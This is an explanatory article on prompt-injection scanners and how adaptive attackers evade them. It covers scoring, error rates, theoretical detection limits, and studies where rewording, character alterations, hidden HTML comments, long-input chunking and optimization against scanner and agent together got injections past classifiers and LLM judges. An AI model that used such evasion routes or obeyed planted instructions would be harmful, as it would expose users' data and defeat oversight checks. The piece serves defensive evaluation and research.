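# Can guardrail classifiers that screen for prompt injection be attacked themselves?

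## How a prompt-injection scanner works

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is possible because the model receives a single stream of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, and anything the application has fetched, such as an email or a web page. Nothing in that stream reliably marks which sentences the model should obey and which are only material to work on. Many developers therefore use a scanner, a program that checks text for prompt injection before the language model, called the protected model, acts on it. The scanner is usually a machine-learning model too, and it makes errors that an attacker can look for.

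Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page about baking bread, and the page's author has added a line telling any AI that reads it to end with a poem about the sea. If the summary ends with a poem, the injection worked. This is an indirect injection because the instruction came from a document. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules. The poem is harmless, but other injected instructions can do damage. Microsoft's documentation for its scanner Prompt Shields gives the example of a document with an instruction to announce a security breach on the company blog. An assistant with access to the blog could publish the announcement.

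Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and the two terms often appear together. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for instance to steal private data or delete files. Most scanners on the market look for both.

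A scanner can check text at more than one point in an application. Prompt Shields checks the user's message for attacks by the user. It also checks for hidden instructions in documents that arrive with a request and in results that tools return. Agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a mailbox. Checking tool results matters most for agents because every call brings in text that the application did not write.

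### From text to verdict

Most dedicated scanners are encoder classifiers, small fine-tuned models that turn a text into an attack score and generate no text. Meta offers the widely used Llama Prompt Guard 2 for download in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card gives enough detail to trace how the larger model processes the bread page.

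The scanner first cuts the page into tokens, fragments of words that average about four characters in English. Odd spacing can break a familiar phrase into fragments that were rare in the classifier's training data. Meta changed the tokenizer, the component that does the cutting, to resist such tricks.

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly 2,000 characters. Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel. A page of 10,000 tokens makes at least 20 segments, each with its own score, and the application has to combine those scores. If it flags the page whenever any segment looks like an attack, each additional segment raises the chance of a false alarm. If one in a hundred harmless segments triggers a false alarm and errors are independent (a simplification), about 18 percent of harmless pages of that length would be flagged. Cutting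 the text off at the limit takes less computation but is less safe. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which documents another popular classifier, does this, so a developer who copies it unchanged never scans anything past the first 512 tokens.

Within a segment, the encoder processes all the tokens together and represents each in the light of its neighbors. A final layer boils this down to two raw numbers, *b* for "benign" and *m* for "malicious", and a standard formula called the softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

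p = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ)

If *m* and *b* are equal, the score is 0.5, and if *m* exceeds *b* by 3, the score is about 0.95. In the examples on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation page, a short greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt attack scores 1.000. The score has the form of a probability, but it isn't necessarily calibrated. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so nine in ten of the texts that score 0.9 would be attacks.

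The application then compares the score with a threshold and flags the text if the score reaches it. The usual default is 0.5. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) instead set the threshold for each scanner it tested so that only 1 percent of a sample of harmless prompts exceeded it. The right threshold depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms would each do, and on how rare attacks are in the application's traffic.

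The developer decides what happens to a flagged text. The developer can block it, but Microsoft and Google also let customers log the detection and send the text on, which is useful for finding out how often a scanner would have interrupted legitimate work. Another option is to escalate. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at eBay of a pipeline that allows texts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and defers uncertain ones to a slower and more capable reviewer.

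A scanner's results depend on what its classifier has learned to call an attack. Meta defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override instructions that the model has already received, regardless of whether it is harmful or likely to succeed. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it in the second version because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". Read literally, the narrower definition leaves out the line about the poem, and arguably the blog post too, because each adds a task without telling the model to disregard anything.

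### The scanners in use

Protect AI's classifier, now in its second version, dates from 2024 and labels text as either benign or injection. It works only in English and does not detect jailbreaks. Protect AI recommends against running it on system prompts (the developer's own standing instructions) because it raises false alarms there. PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was first released as InjecGuard and renamed because of a licensing problem. It is designed to reduce over-defense, which means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack, for instance in its vocabulary. PIGuard, Protect AI's model and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 all descend from DeBERTa, a family of open-source encoders from Microsoft. They are therefore less independent than they appear, and a developer who combines two of them may gain less than expected.

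The large cloud companies sell scanning as a hosted service. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields as part of its Foundry platform. It returns true or false for each kind of attack. The sample request in Microsoft's documentation specifies an API version (2024-10-01-preview) but not a version of the detection model. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 10,000 characters per prompt, with up to five documents.

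Google's equivalent is Model Armor, which screens both the text going into a model and the model's answers. Customers choose among three sensitivity levels instead of setting a numerical threshold. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service does not decode encoded text such as Base64, and it inspects each prompt without the earlier conversation. If an instruction is split across several messages, the filter therefore never checks it as a whole.

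Model Armor's public version numbers change quickly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record that version 4 became the "Latest" option on 18 September 2026, while version 3 became "Stable" in most regions. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a 12 November 2026 update to version 4 that increases detection of indirect injections. Two Model Armor customers may therefore be running different detectors, and published test results are hard to interpret without the version and date.

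Model Armor's input limit is 65,536 tokens, far higher than that of the small classifiers. When a text exceeds this limit and the filter has found no attack, Google Cloud returns a result meaning "skipped" rather than "no match". An application that blocks only positive matches would let such a text through without a complete scan.

Unlike an encoder classifier, an LLM judge is a generative language model, often a large general-purpose one, that a developer prompts to check whether a text is an attack or breaks a policy. Lan and colleagues prompted GPT-5.5 to output a probability of attack, a yes-or-no decision and a short rationale. The model generates this probability as text in its answer rather than computing it with a softmax over two classes.

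Judges are much slower than classifiers. In the eBay test, the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 took an average of 43.8 milliseconds per text, while the GPT-5.5 judge took 3,890, nearly ninety times as long. The judge's figure includes network delay because it ran remotely, whereas the classifier ran locally. Hardware and text length also affect speed, and Meta reports 92.4 milliseconds for the same classifier on a full 512-token window. These factors are too small to explain the whole gap. An agent that reads twenty tool results one after another would wait under a second in total for the classifier and 78 seconds for the judge.

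The slower scanner caught far more attacks. With the threshold at 0.5, the judge missed 17 percent of attacks and flagged 13 percent of harmless texts, while the classifier missed 93 percent and flagged 10 percent. However, about 86 percent of the attacks came from a single collection of indirect injections called BIPIA. When Biswas used the same collection, he removed whole categories, such as instructions to recommend a book, because a scanner is arguably right to give them a low score. Some of the classifier's misses at eBay may reflect a similar disagreement over what counts as an attack, but probably not all of them do.

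Other scanners check how a model reacts to a text. For example, a scanner can place the suspect text beside a question with a known answer and check whether a test model still answers correctly.

### Counting the errors

In this example, which uses invented counts, a team runs a scanner on 1,000 harmless documents and 200 attacks, and the scanner catches 170 of the attacks. The team then has an attacker rewrite those 170, scans them again, and gives the protected model any that pass.

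| Measure | What it counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | harmless texts that the scanner flags | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | attacks that the scanner passes | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | attacks that the scanner flags | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Bypass rate | flagged attacks that the scanner passes once altered | 68 of 170 | 40% |
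| Attack success rate (ASR) | altered attacks that reach the attacker's goal | 17 of 170 | 10% |

The false-negative and true-positive rates always add up to one. The bypass rate and the attack success rate have no such fixed relation, so one can't be read as the other. In the example, 68 rewritten attacks got past the scanner but only 17 achieved anything, perhaps because the protected model did not follow the others or because the rewriting had garbled the instruction. A bypass rate alone does not measure how the protected model responds. Researchers also calculate attack success rates differently. Some count single attempts, while others count the share of targets successfully attacked within a stated number of attempts, which rises as more attempts are allowed.

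### What an attacker can see, and what an attacker can want

How hard a scanner is to attack depends partly on how much the attacker can observe. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a text would lower its score. An attacker who sees only the scores can submit texts and check whether each small change helped. An attacker who sees only the verdict gets a yes or no for each text, and can't detect a change in the score unless it crosses the threshold.

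Anyone who downloads a copy of a public classifier has the first level of access to it. Running a copy privately gives a company little protection, because an attacker can practice on the public one. Prompt Shields, which answers only true or false, gives verdict-only access. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may not even see the verdict, unless they open an account with the same service and test their text there first.

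Access to a scanner matters because it helps an attacker adapt to it. A static test runs the scanner on a fixed list of attacks written without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the text based on how the defense works or responds. Nasr and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on two defenses that are not scanners but rely on how the protected model's prompt is worded. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while an automated search that adapted to each defense succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. The researchers argue that a fair test should assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This is the normal assumption in computer security, though it describes the worst case rather than the typical one.

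The most familiar aim is evasion, which means changing an attack so that its score falls below the scanner's threshold while the protected model still follows the instruction. The bypass rate measures only the first of these two conditions.

Because an LLM judge follows instructions written in ordinary language, an attacker can also try to manipulate its judgment through the text it inspects, for instance by addressing the judge directly. Biswas notes that encoder classifiers lack this weakness. An encoder can still give a wrong score, but the text cannot redirect it to a different task, because it does not follow instructions or write answers.

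An attacker may also want the scanner to block a harmless document. If a few alarming words in a customer's complaint or a supplier's invoice are enough to get it blocked, anyone who can insert those words can keep the document from reaching the assistant. This attack exploits over-defense, the tendency to flag harmless text as an attack. Li and colleagues tested leading scanners on 339 harmless texts containing words common in attacks and found that accuracy fell to around 60 percent, close to chance. The test involved no attacker, so it is evidence of a weakness but not that anyone has exploited it. Lowering the scanner's threshold to stop evasion makes the weakness worse, because harmless text is then flagged at a lower score.

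## Why a scanner can pass text that the model obeys

A scanner turns a text into a score, while the protected model combines the same text with everything else in its prompt and produces an answer or an action. Developers usually train the two separately, on different data and for different purposes, so there is little reason to expect them to agree on every text. An attacker needs a text that the scanner treats as harmless and the model treats as an instruction.

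If s(x) is the scanner's score for a text x and t is the threshold, an attack succeeds only when both of these conditions hold:

- s(x) < t, so the scanner passes the text
- the protected model does what x tells it to do

The attack fails if the scanner's score reaches the threshold and the application blocks flagged text, because the instruction never reaches the model. It also fails if the text passes but the model doesn't follow the instruction.

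Detecting an injection is therefore a different task from predicting whether it will work. Gupta and Tembey (2026) call the two "distinct events" in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They tested five detection methods on two open models, and two of the methods were better at distinguishing harmless text from failed attacks than from successful ones. One plausible reason is that blatant attacks are the easiest to recognize, both for a detector and for a model trained to ignore them.

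### The same words, a different label

Even a perfect reader can't always tell from the words alone whether a text is an attack. In the model card for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the 2024 predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, the example of an injection is a polite request to recommend one product above all others. The request is an attack when a third party puts it on a website that a language model reads during a search, but an ordinary instruction when a user types it into a chat.

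Meta dealt with this by giving the first Prompt Guard two attack labels. It advised developers to act on both when scanning third-party content, but only on the jailbreak label when scanning users' messages, because users need some freedom in how they address an application. The classifier had no information about where a text came from, so developers accounted for the source by choosing which labels to act on. Prompt Guard 2 has only one attack label, which removes that choice, but developers can still set a lower threshold for web pages than for users' messages.

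*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of indirect injections, defines them partly by their source. Instructions from the user set the task, so they can't be indirect injections. Knowing the source isn't always enough to identify an injection, because an attacker inside an organization can email a colleague an injected instruction, and the colleague's assistant may treat internal email as trusted. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building the separation between trusted and untrusted text into the model. It assumes that the application will label each span of text with its origin, so under this proposal the defender can't rely on the model to infer the origin from the content.

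*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an attacker plants a false note among those an agent stores about its user. The note says the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the user has 20. It is worded like a true note, and a scanner can't check the user's playlists. The note contains no instruction, so it isn't a prompt injection in the sense used here, but it shows how little an attacker may have to leave in the text for a scanner to detect.

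### A limit on scanners that read only the text

The overlap between attacks and harmless text puts a ceiling on how well any text-only scanner can do. Let P(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen attack consists of the text x, and Q(x) the same for a randomly chosen harmless text. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text occurs in both. It also equals the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets of texts A.

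The limit follows from this last property. Once the threshold is fixed, a scanner flags some set of texts A. The share of attacks in that set, P(A), is the true-positive rate, and the share of harmless texts in it, Q(A), is the false-positive rate. Therefore

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.2 and the developer tolerates a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the scanner can catch at most 21 percent of attacks, no matter how large the classifier is or how good its training data is.

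Suppose that 20 percent of attacks use phrases that never occur in harmless text, while the other 80 percent are plain requests with the same distribution as harmless texts. The distance is 0.2. A scanner can catch the first 20 percent without any false alarms. To catch more, it has to flag plain requests. Since nothing in those requests separates attacks from harmless text, each percentage point of false alarms adds only 0.8 points of detection. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the scanner catches 20.8 percent of attacks, just under the ceiling.

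The inequality is standard statistics, and most recent discussion of it concerns detectors of AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied it to those detectors and proved that the bound is tight, meaning that in some cases a detector can reach it exactly. The proof doesn't depend on what the two classes of text are, so the same bound applies to attacks and harmless text. AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, has a matching upper bound of ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.68 when TV is 0.2.

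*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that detection is less hopeless than this suggests. If a detector can pool many independent samples from one source, the distance between the two classes approaches 1 exponentially fast. An application that receives hundreds of messages from one account might exploit this, but a scanner checking one planted web page usually can't.

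More context can also raise the limit on how well a detector can perform. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that the overlap depends on what the detector receives, so the limit changes when it receives more information. Requests to recommend a product are common in users' messages but should be much rarer in the body of an invoice, for example. If a scanner receives the document type along with the text, it can compare an invoice with other invoices instead of with everything people write.

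The attacker, however, chooses P, the distribution of attack texts, while Q comes from the harmless text that customers and websites produce. Phrasing instructions like everyday business prose moves P toward Q and lowers the best performance that any text-only scanner could achieve. The attacker still needs the model to comply, and text that closely resembles harmless prose may no longer move it to act. But this constraint can be weak, as Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to reach success rates above 90 percent against three scanners.

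Nobody knows the distance for real traffic. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, warns that a classifier's results can only give a lower bound on it, since poor results may just mean that the classifier is poor. On a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The distance on that benchmark is therefore at least 0.965, so the ceiling hardly matters there, but the figure doesn't carry over to other texts an attacker might choose.

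The ceiling also doesn't explain the worst misses that Biswas found. On indirect injections with harmless-looking instructions, the three encoder classifiers had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. An LLM judge reached 0.909 on the same collection. Ignoring sampling error, the AUROC formula implies that the distance between the injected and benign text is at least 0.57, so the text contained a difference that the encoders failed to use.

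A scanner's speed may also limit what it can catch. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that no filter much faster than the model it protects can reject every adversarial prompt for every model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computation to solve. Roughly, the model has time to solve a puzzle and recover the instruction hidden in it, but the faster filter doesn't. Both the prompts and the model are constructed for the proof, so the result doesn't show how often today's scanners fail.

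### Harmful wording or injected instruction?

To test what the encoders were responding to, if not the injection, Biswas independently varied an instruction's wording and position. The wording was either openly harmful, such as a scam, or harmless-looking, such as an order to translate the output or replace words with emoji. The instruction appeared either alone or inside a document. A scanner that recognizes injections should give an instruction a higher score when it is inside a document, where instructions to the model don't belong. If a scanner reacts to harmful content instead, its score should depend mostly on the wording and little on the position.

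| Mean attack score | Harmless-looking, alone | Harmless-looking, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

None of the scanners behaved like an injection detector. Adding an instruction to a document lowered the mean score in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth it rose only from 0.001 to 0.005.

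Biswas concludes that the scanners respond to harmful content. The table clearly supports this only for the larger Prompt Guard 2, which scored harmful instructions many times higher in both positions. Contrary to this explanation, Protect AI's classifier scored the harmless-looking instructions higher than the harmful ones when they stood alone. Its main weakness seems to be the surrounding document. In a follow-up test, Biswas placed the same instructions in 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. The mean score was 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding, so length alone can't explain the drop.

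The table reports mean scores, and a few high scores among many near zero can produce the same mean as uniformly low scores. In the most important column, which covers harmless-looking instructions in a document, two of the three means are above the very low thresholds that Biswas used elsewhere in the study (0.028 for Protect AI and 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2). A developer therefore can't tell from the table how many of these injections would pass. Biswas calls the experiment exploratory and wants others to repeat it with different scanners and data.

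The Prompt Guard 2 result may simply reflect Meta's narrow definition of an attack, because an order to translate the output doesn't try to override earlier instructions.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also finds that detectors rely on vocabulary. Classifiers based on word frequencies did well on a benchmark whose attacks contained telltale phrases, but one such classifier did about as well as chance on harmless prompts full of attack-like wording. Flagging harmless prompts is called over-defense, and it has the same cause as missing attacks. The scanner learned which words tend to accompany attacks, so it can flag harmless prompts that contain those words and miss attacks that use others.

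### Do the missed injections work?

A miss matters only if the protected model then follows the instruction. Biswas tested this by giving 210 documents, each with an injected instruction, to two small open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models were asked to summarize each document, and their prompts contained no other defense. Where possible, a program looked for concrete signs of compliance, such as emoji, a scam link or output in another language. A separate language model judged the rest. Biswas also ran the documents without injections, to avoid counting things the models would have done anyway.

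The 7-billion-parameter model followed 41 percent of the injections and the smaller one 43 percent. Both always followed the instruction to substitute emoji. The table combines the larger model's results with the scanners' verdicts. Its last column gives the share of all 210 injections that met both conditions of success.

| Scanner | Injections passed | Success rate among those passed | Success rate among those caught | Passed and successful |
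|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 68% | 38% | 46% | 26% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 56% | 44% | 37% | 25% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 95% | 42% | 27% | 40% |

Biswas found no sign that the scanners mostly missed weak attacks. If they had, the injections they passed would have succeeded much less often than those they caught. For each scanner, though, the confidence intervals of the two success rates overlap, and the same is true for the smaller model. The overlap doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and the comparison is very weak evidence for the 22-million-parameter scanner, which caught only 11 injections. Still, these results don't support the hope that a scanner will at least stop the attacks that work. Of the injections that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model, Protect AI's classifier had passed 64 percent and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had passed 60 percent.

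These percentages depend on the setup. All the injections came from one collection, BIPIA, and appeared at the end of the document. Biswas chose the thresholds using directly typed prompts, so they may work poorly on documents. Larger models, or models trained to resist injection, might follow fewer of the instructions, which would lower the last column even if the scanner were no better.

Biswas also tested how rewording injections to evade a scanner changes their effect on the model. A language model reworded 91 of the injections to sound like ordinary document text, and Biswas kept the version that each scanner scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 99 percent of the reworded injections, up from 59 percent of the originals. But the 3-billion-parameter model followed only 15 percent of the reworded instructions, down from 38.5 percent, because the softer phrasing disguised them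 from the model as well as from the scanner.

Of the full set of 210 unaltered injections, 23 percent both passed this scanner and worked on this model. The two sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker who aimed only for a low scanner score would have done worse than one who changed nothing. A more careful attacker would also test each version on a model and leave unchanged any injection that already worked. Biswas therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what rewording can achieve.

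### When the scanner and the model read different text

In these tests, the scanner and the model received the same text. The longest input was 206 tokens, well within the classifiers' 512-token window, so they processed every injection in full. In real applications, the scanner and the model may receive different text, and the scanner can then pass an attack it would have caught if it had received the same text as the model.

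A scanner can miss an attack because the input is long. A model may take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that scanners that inspect long inputs in pieces can pass malicious instructions that the protected model still understands from the whole. A scanner and a model can also process unusual spelling or symbols differently. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six protection systems, including Microsoft's and Meta's, and found that altering characters and words could evade detection while preserving the attack, in some instances with up to 100 percent success.

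A human reviewer can also see different text from what the model receives. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context*, an attacker puts an instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but an agent may read. A person who approves the page after viewing it in a browser hasn't seen the instruction.

A developer can close part of the gap by scanning the exact string that the model will receive, after any cleaning, decoding or conversion, but this doesn't address the difference in length.

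## What happened when attackers adapted to the scanner

Most public benchmark results for scanners come from static tests, which tend to overstate a scanner's strength, partly because a benchmark contains fewer distinct attacks than its size suggests. Benchmark makers typically combine a few templates with many tasks and documents, so a scanner can do well by recognizing the templates. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, count about 50 templates behind the roughly 35,000 cases in BIPIA, and only two behind WASP, a benchmark for web agents.

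A low attack success rate in a static test may also be due to the protected model's own resistance. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a standard static attack against an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, and the attack succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. Even a scanner that caught nothing would have appeared to stop nearly every attack on that agent.

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it so slightly that a person barely notices. Several groups proposed detectors for altered images, and Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). One was a second neural network trained to tell altered images from natural ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98 percent of the altered images when the attacker didn't know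 it was there.

Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and the detector as one system with an extra label, "altered", and searched for images that this system would label as the wrong digit. They succeeded every time, with images only about 10 percent further from the originals than those that fooled the classifier alone. The detector's 98 percent had measured how well it recognized images altered by one method, and the new attack used a different one. All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them, although two made the attacks noticeably harder on simple images.

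### An attacker with copies of the scanner and the model

The same idea works on text. An attacker who has the weights of both the scanner and the protected model can work on fooling the two together. Let L_attack be a number that falls as the agent becomes more likely to obey, and L_detect one that falls as the scanner becomes more likely to call the text harmless. The attacker then looks for text that makes

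α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

as small as possible, where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each goal gets.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used this approach, or improved the two terms in turn, to attack detectors protecting agents built on two small open models. On 100 test cases, Protect AI's classifier caught 61 percent of the original injections. After the researchers added text optimized against it, the classifier caught 1 percent with one agent and 10 percent with the other. With the first agent, an LLM judge's detection rate fell from 34 percent to zero.

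The researchers also tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It caught 65 percent of attacks containing optimized gibberish, but 1 percent when they optimized for readable text instead. The improbable text it detected was a side effect of one attack method, and attackers could avoid producing it.

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against each one. On the agent built on Llama 3, the original injections succeeded only 9 percent of the time with no defense, so the optimization must have made the attacks more effective against the model as well as harder to detect. The drop in detection rate is therefore better evidence about the scanner than the attack success rate.

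The attacker in this study had a lot of help, including the weights of both the scanner and the agent's model. Having the scanner's weights is realistic for a public classifier, but most commercial agents run on models whose weights are secret. The researchers also optimized the attack text separately for each test case, and they didn't test any combination of defenses.

### An attacker who sees the scanner's score

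Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker less information and tested more widely. They attacked 12 defenses: three based on prompt wording, three that train the protected model, four scanners, and two detectors (Data Sentinel and MELON) that rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. The scanners were Protect AI's classifier, PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor.

They tested the scanners in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent carries out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, and some of the tool results contain injected instructions. For each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, an automated search tried a text on the complete system and revised it based on the result, up to 800 times. The feedback included the scanner's score and whether it had flagged the text.

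The table gives the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is the template that comes with AgentDojo. The median query count covers only successful searches.

| Scanner | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
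| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the search got past it in 71 percent of cases, making it the clearest example of how a static test can mislead. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the static attack, so their results reflect poor detection more than the effect of adaptation.

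The attack's success rate also depended on the protected model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75 percent of cases without a scanner, 56 percent with Model Armor and 49 percent with PIGuard. The Protect AI figures aren't quite comparable with the others. That classifier sometimes misclassified the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, so the researchers excluded the goals this made impossible.

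The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent finished with each scanner in place. Nasr and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of false alarms, but they aren't false-positive rates. An agent can fail a whole task because the scanner removed one tool result it needed, so a fairly modest false-positive rate can make many tasks fail. If a task depends on five tool results and the scanner wrongly removes each with a probability of 12 percent, independently of the others, about 47 percent of tasks fail. PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier reduced the share of tasks finished by roughly that proportion. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the scanners would keep even the little resistance to attacks they showed if developers tuned them to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

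The 90 percent figure is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 texts worked, when the attacker could tailor the text to one known user request and see the scanner's score each time. This result refutes any claim that these scanners are robust, but it doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary attacker's next malicious email will get through.

The researchers assumed an attacker with large resources, but most successful searches didn't need them. The median was 13 to 46 queries, which almost anyone could run. The researchers also gave the attacker more access than a real one would usually have. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, let alone the scanner's score.

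### People against scanners

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had worked. The organizers didn't tell them whether a defense was present.

The people and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, covering scanners and other defenses. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison favors the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

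Surprisingly, submissions to the contest had higher success rates with Prompt Guard 2 protecting the agent than with no scanner on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 percent succeeded with the scanner, compared with 9.3 percent for the same task without it. Success rates were also higher with Protect AI's classifier on all four Gemini settings, while on GPT-5 the rates with and without it both rounded to zero.

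The scanners probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had found one kept submitting trimmed versions of it. Players' skill and effort also probably differed between the two versions of each challenge, and the organizers used only one combination of tasks for each scanner. The success rate per submission depends mostly on who was playing and what they were trying to do, so it is a poor measure of a scanner.

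### Attackers who saw only verdicts

Researchers from Microsoft and several other institutions ran the LLMail-Inject challenge between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. An attacker wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant a question or requested a summary of recent messages. The attack succeeded if it made the assistant send a particular email and escaped detection.

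Participants knew which defense they faced and roughly how it worked. They never saw a score or the assistant's answer, only yes-or-no feedback on whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the defense had failed to detect it, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether the recipient and content were right. This is close to verdict-only access, with some extra information about where an attempt failed.

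In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions succeeded, or less than 1 percent. Another 21,400 made the assistant send exactly the right message but triggered a detector, so the detectors stopped about seven attacks that would have worked for every one that got through. Submissions that evaded the detectors were also less likely to manipulate the assistant. About 4 percent of them made it try to send an email, compared with 19 percent of those the detectors caught. Biswas saw the same trade-off with reworded injections.

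A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate per submission is low. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore counted how many of the teams that attempted a challenge eventually solved it.

The next table gives that share for the scenario where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o mini as the protected model. The number of attempts is an average across all first-phase scenarios and includes only teams that succeeded. The false-positive rates are based on 1,000 real workplace emails from the Enron collection.

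| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's classifier (Prompt Shield) | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0–5.7% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All of them together | 17% | not given | 10.0% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text in the prompt so that the model can tell it apart, so it isn't a scanner. TaskTracker monitors a language model's internal activity while the model processes the email, and its false-positive rate depends on the version. The judge held up best, but it wrongly flagged one in 20 of the Enron emails, while the classifier flagged none. The classifier would have caught more attacks with a lower threshold, so the comparison favors the judge. Some teams needed thousands of attempts and others only a few, which the averages don't show.

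Attackers make slower progress when they can see only the scanner's verdict. According to Nasr and colleagues, an automated search becomes almost random when its only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded, which is why theirs used more detailed feedback.

Ma and colleagues partly solved this problem. Their automated attacker had no information about which defense was in place and received no scores or flags. It planted each text where several user requests would lead the agent to read it, then counted how many times the attack worked. This count is more informative than a single yes or no because it distinguishes texts that work occasionally from those that work reliably. A language model used the counts to propose the next version, and the process ran for only six rounds.

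On an agent using GPT-4o mini, switching from the static to the adaptive attack raised the success rate from zero to 28.0 percent against PIGuard, and from 7.2 to 15.4 percent against Protect AI's classifier. Without any defense, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4 percent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6 percent of the time. These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, but the models, tasks and number of tries all differed, so the restricted feedback can't explain the whole difference.

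The attack's success depended heavily on the user's request. It beat PIGuard 17.3 percent of the time when the user specified exactly what to do, and 54.2 percent of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as completing the items on a to-do list. An injected instruction there can look like one more item on the list, which leaves a scanner very little to detect.

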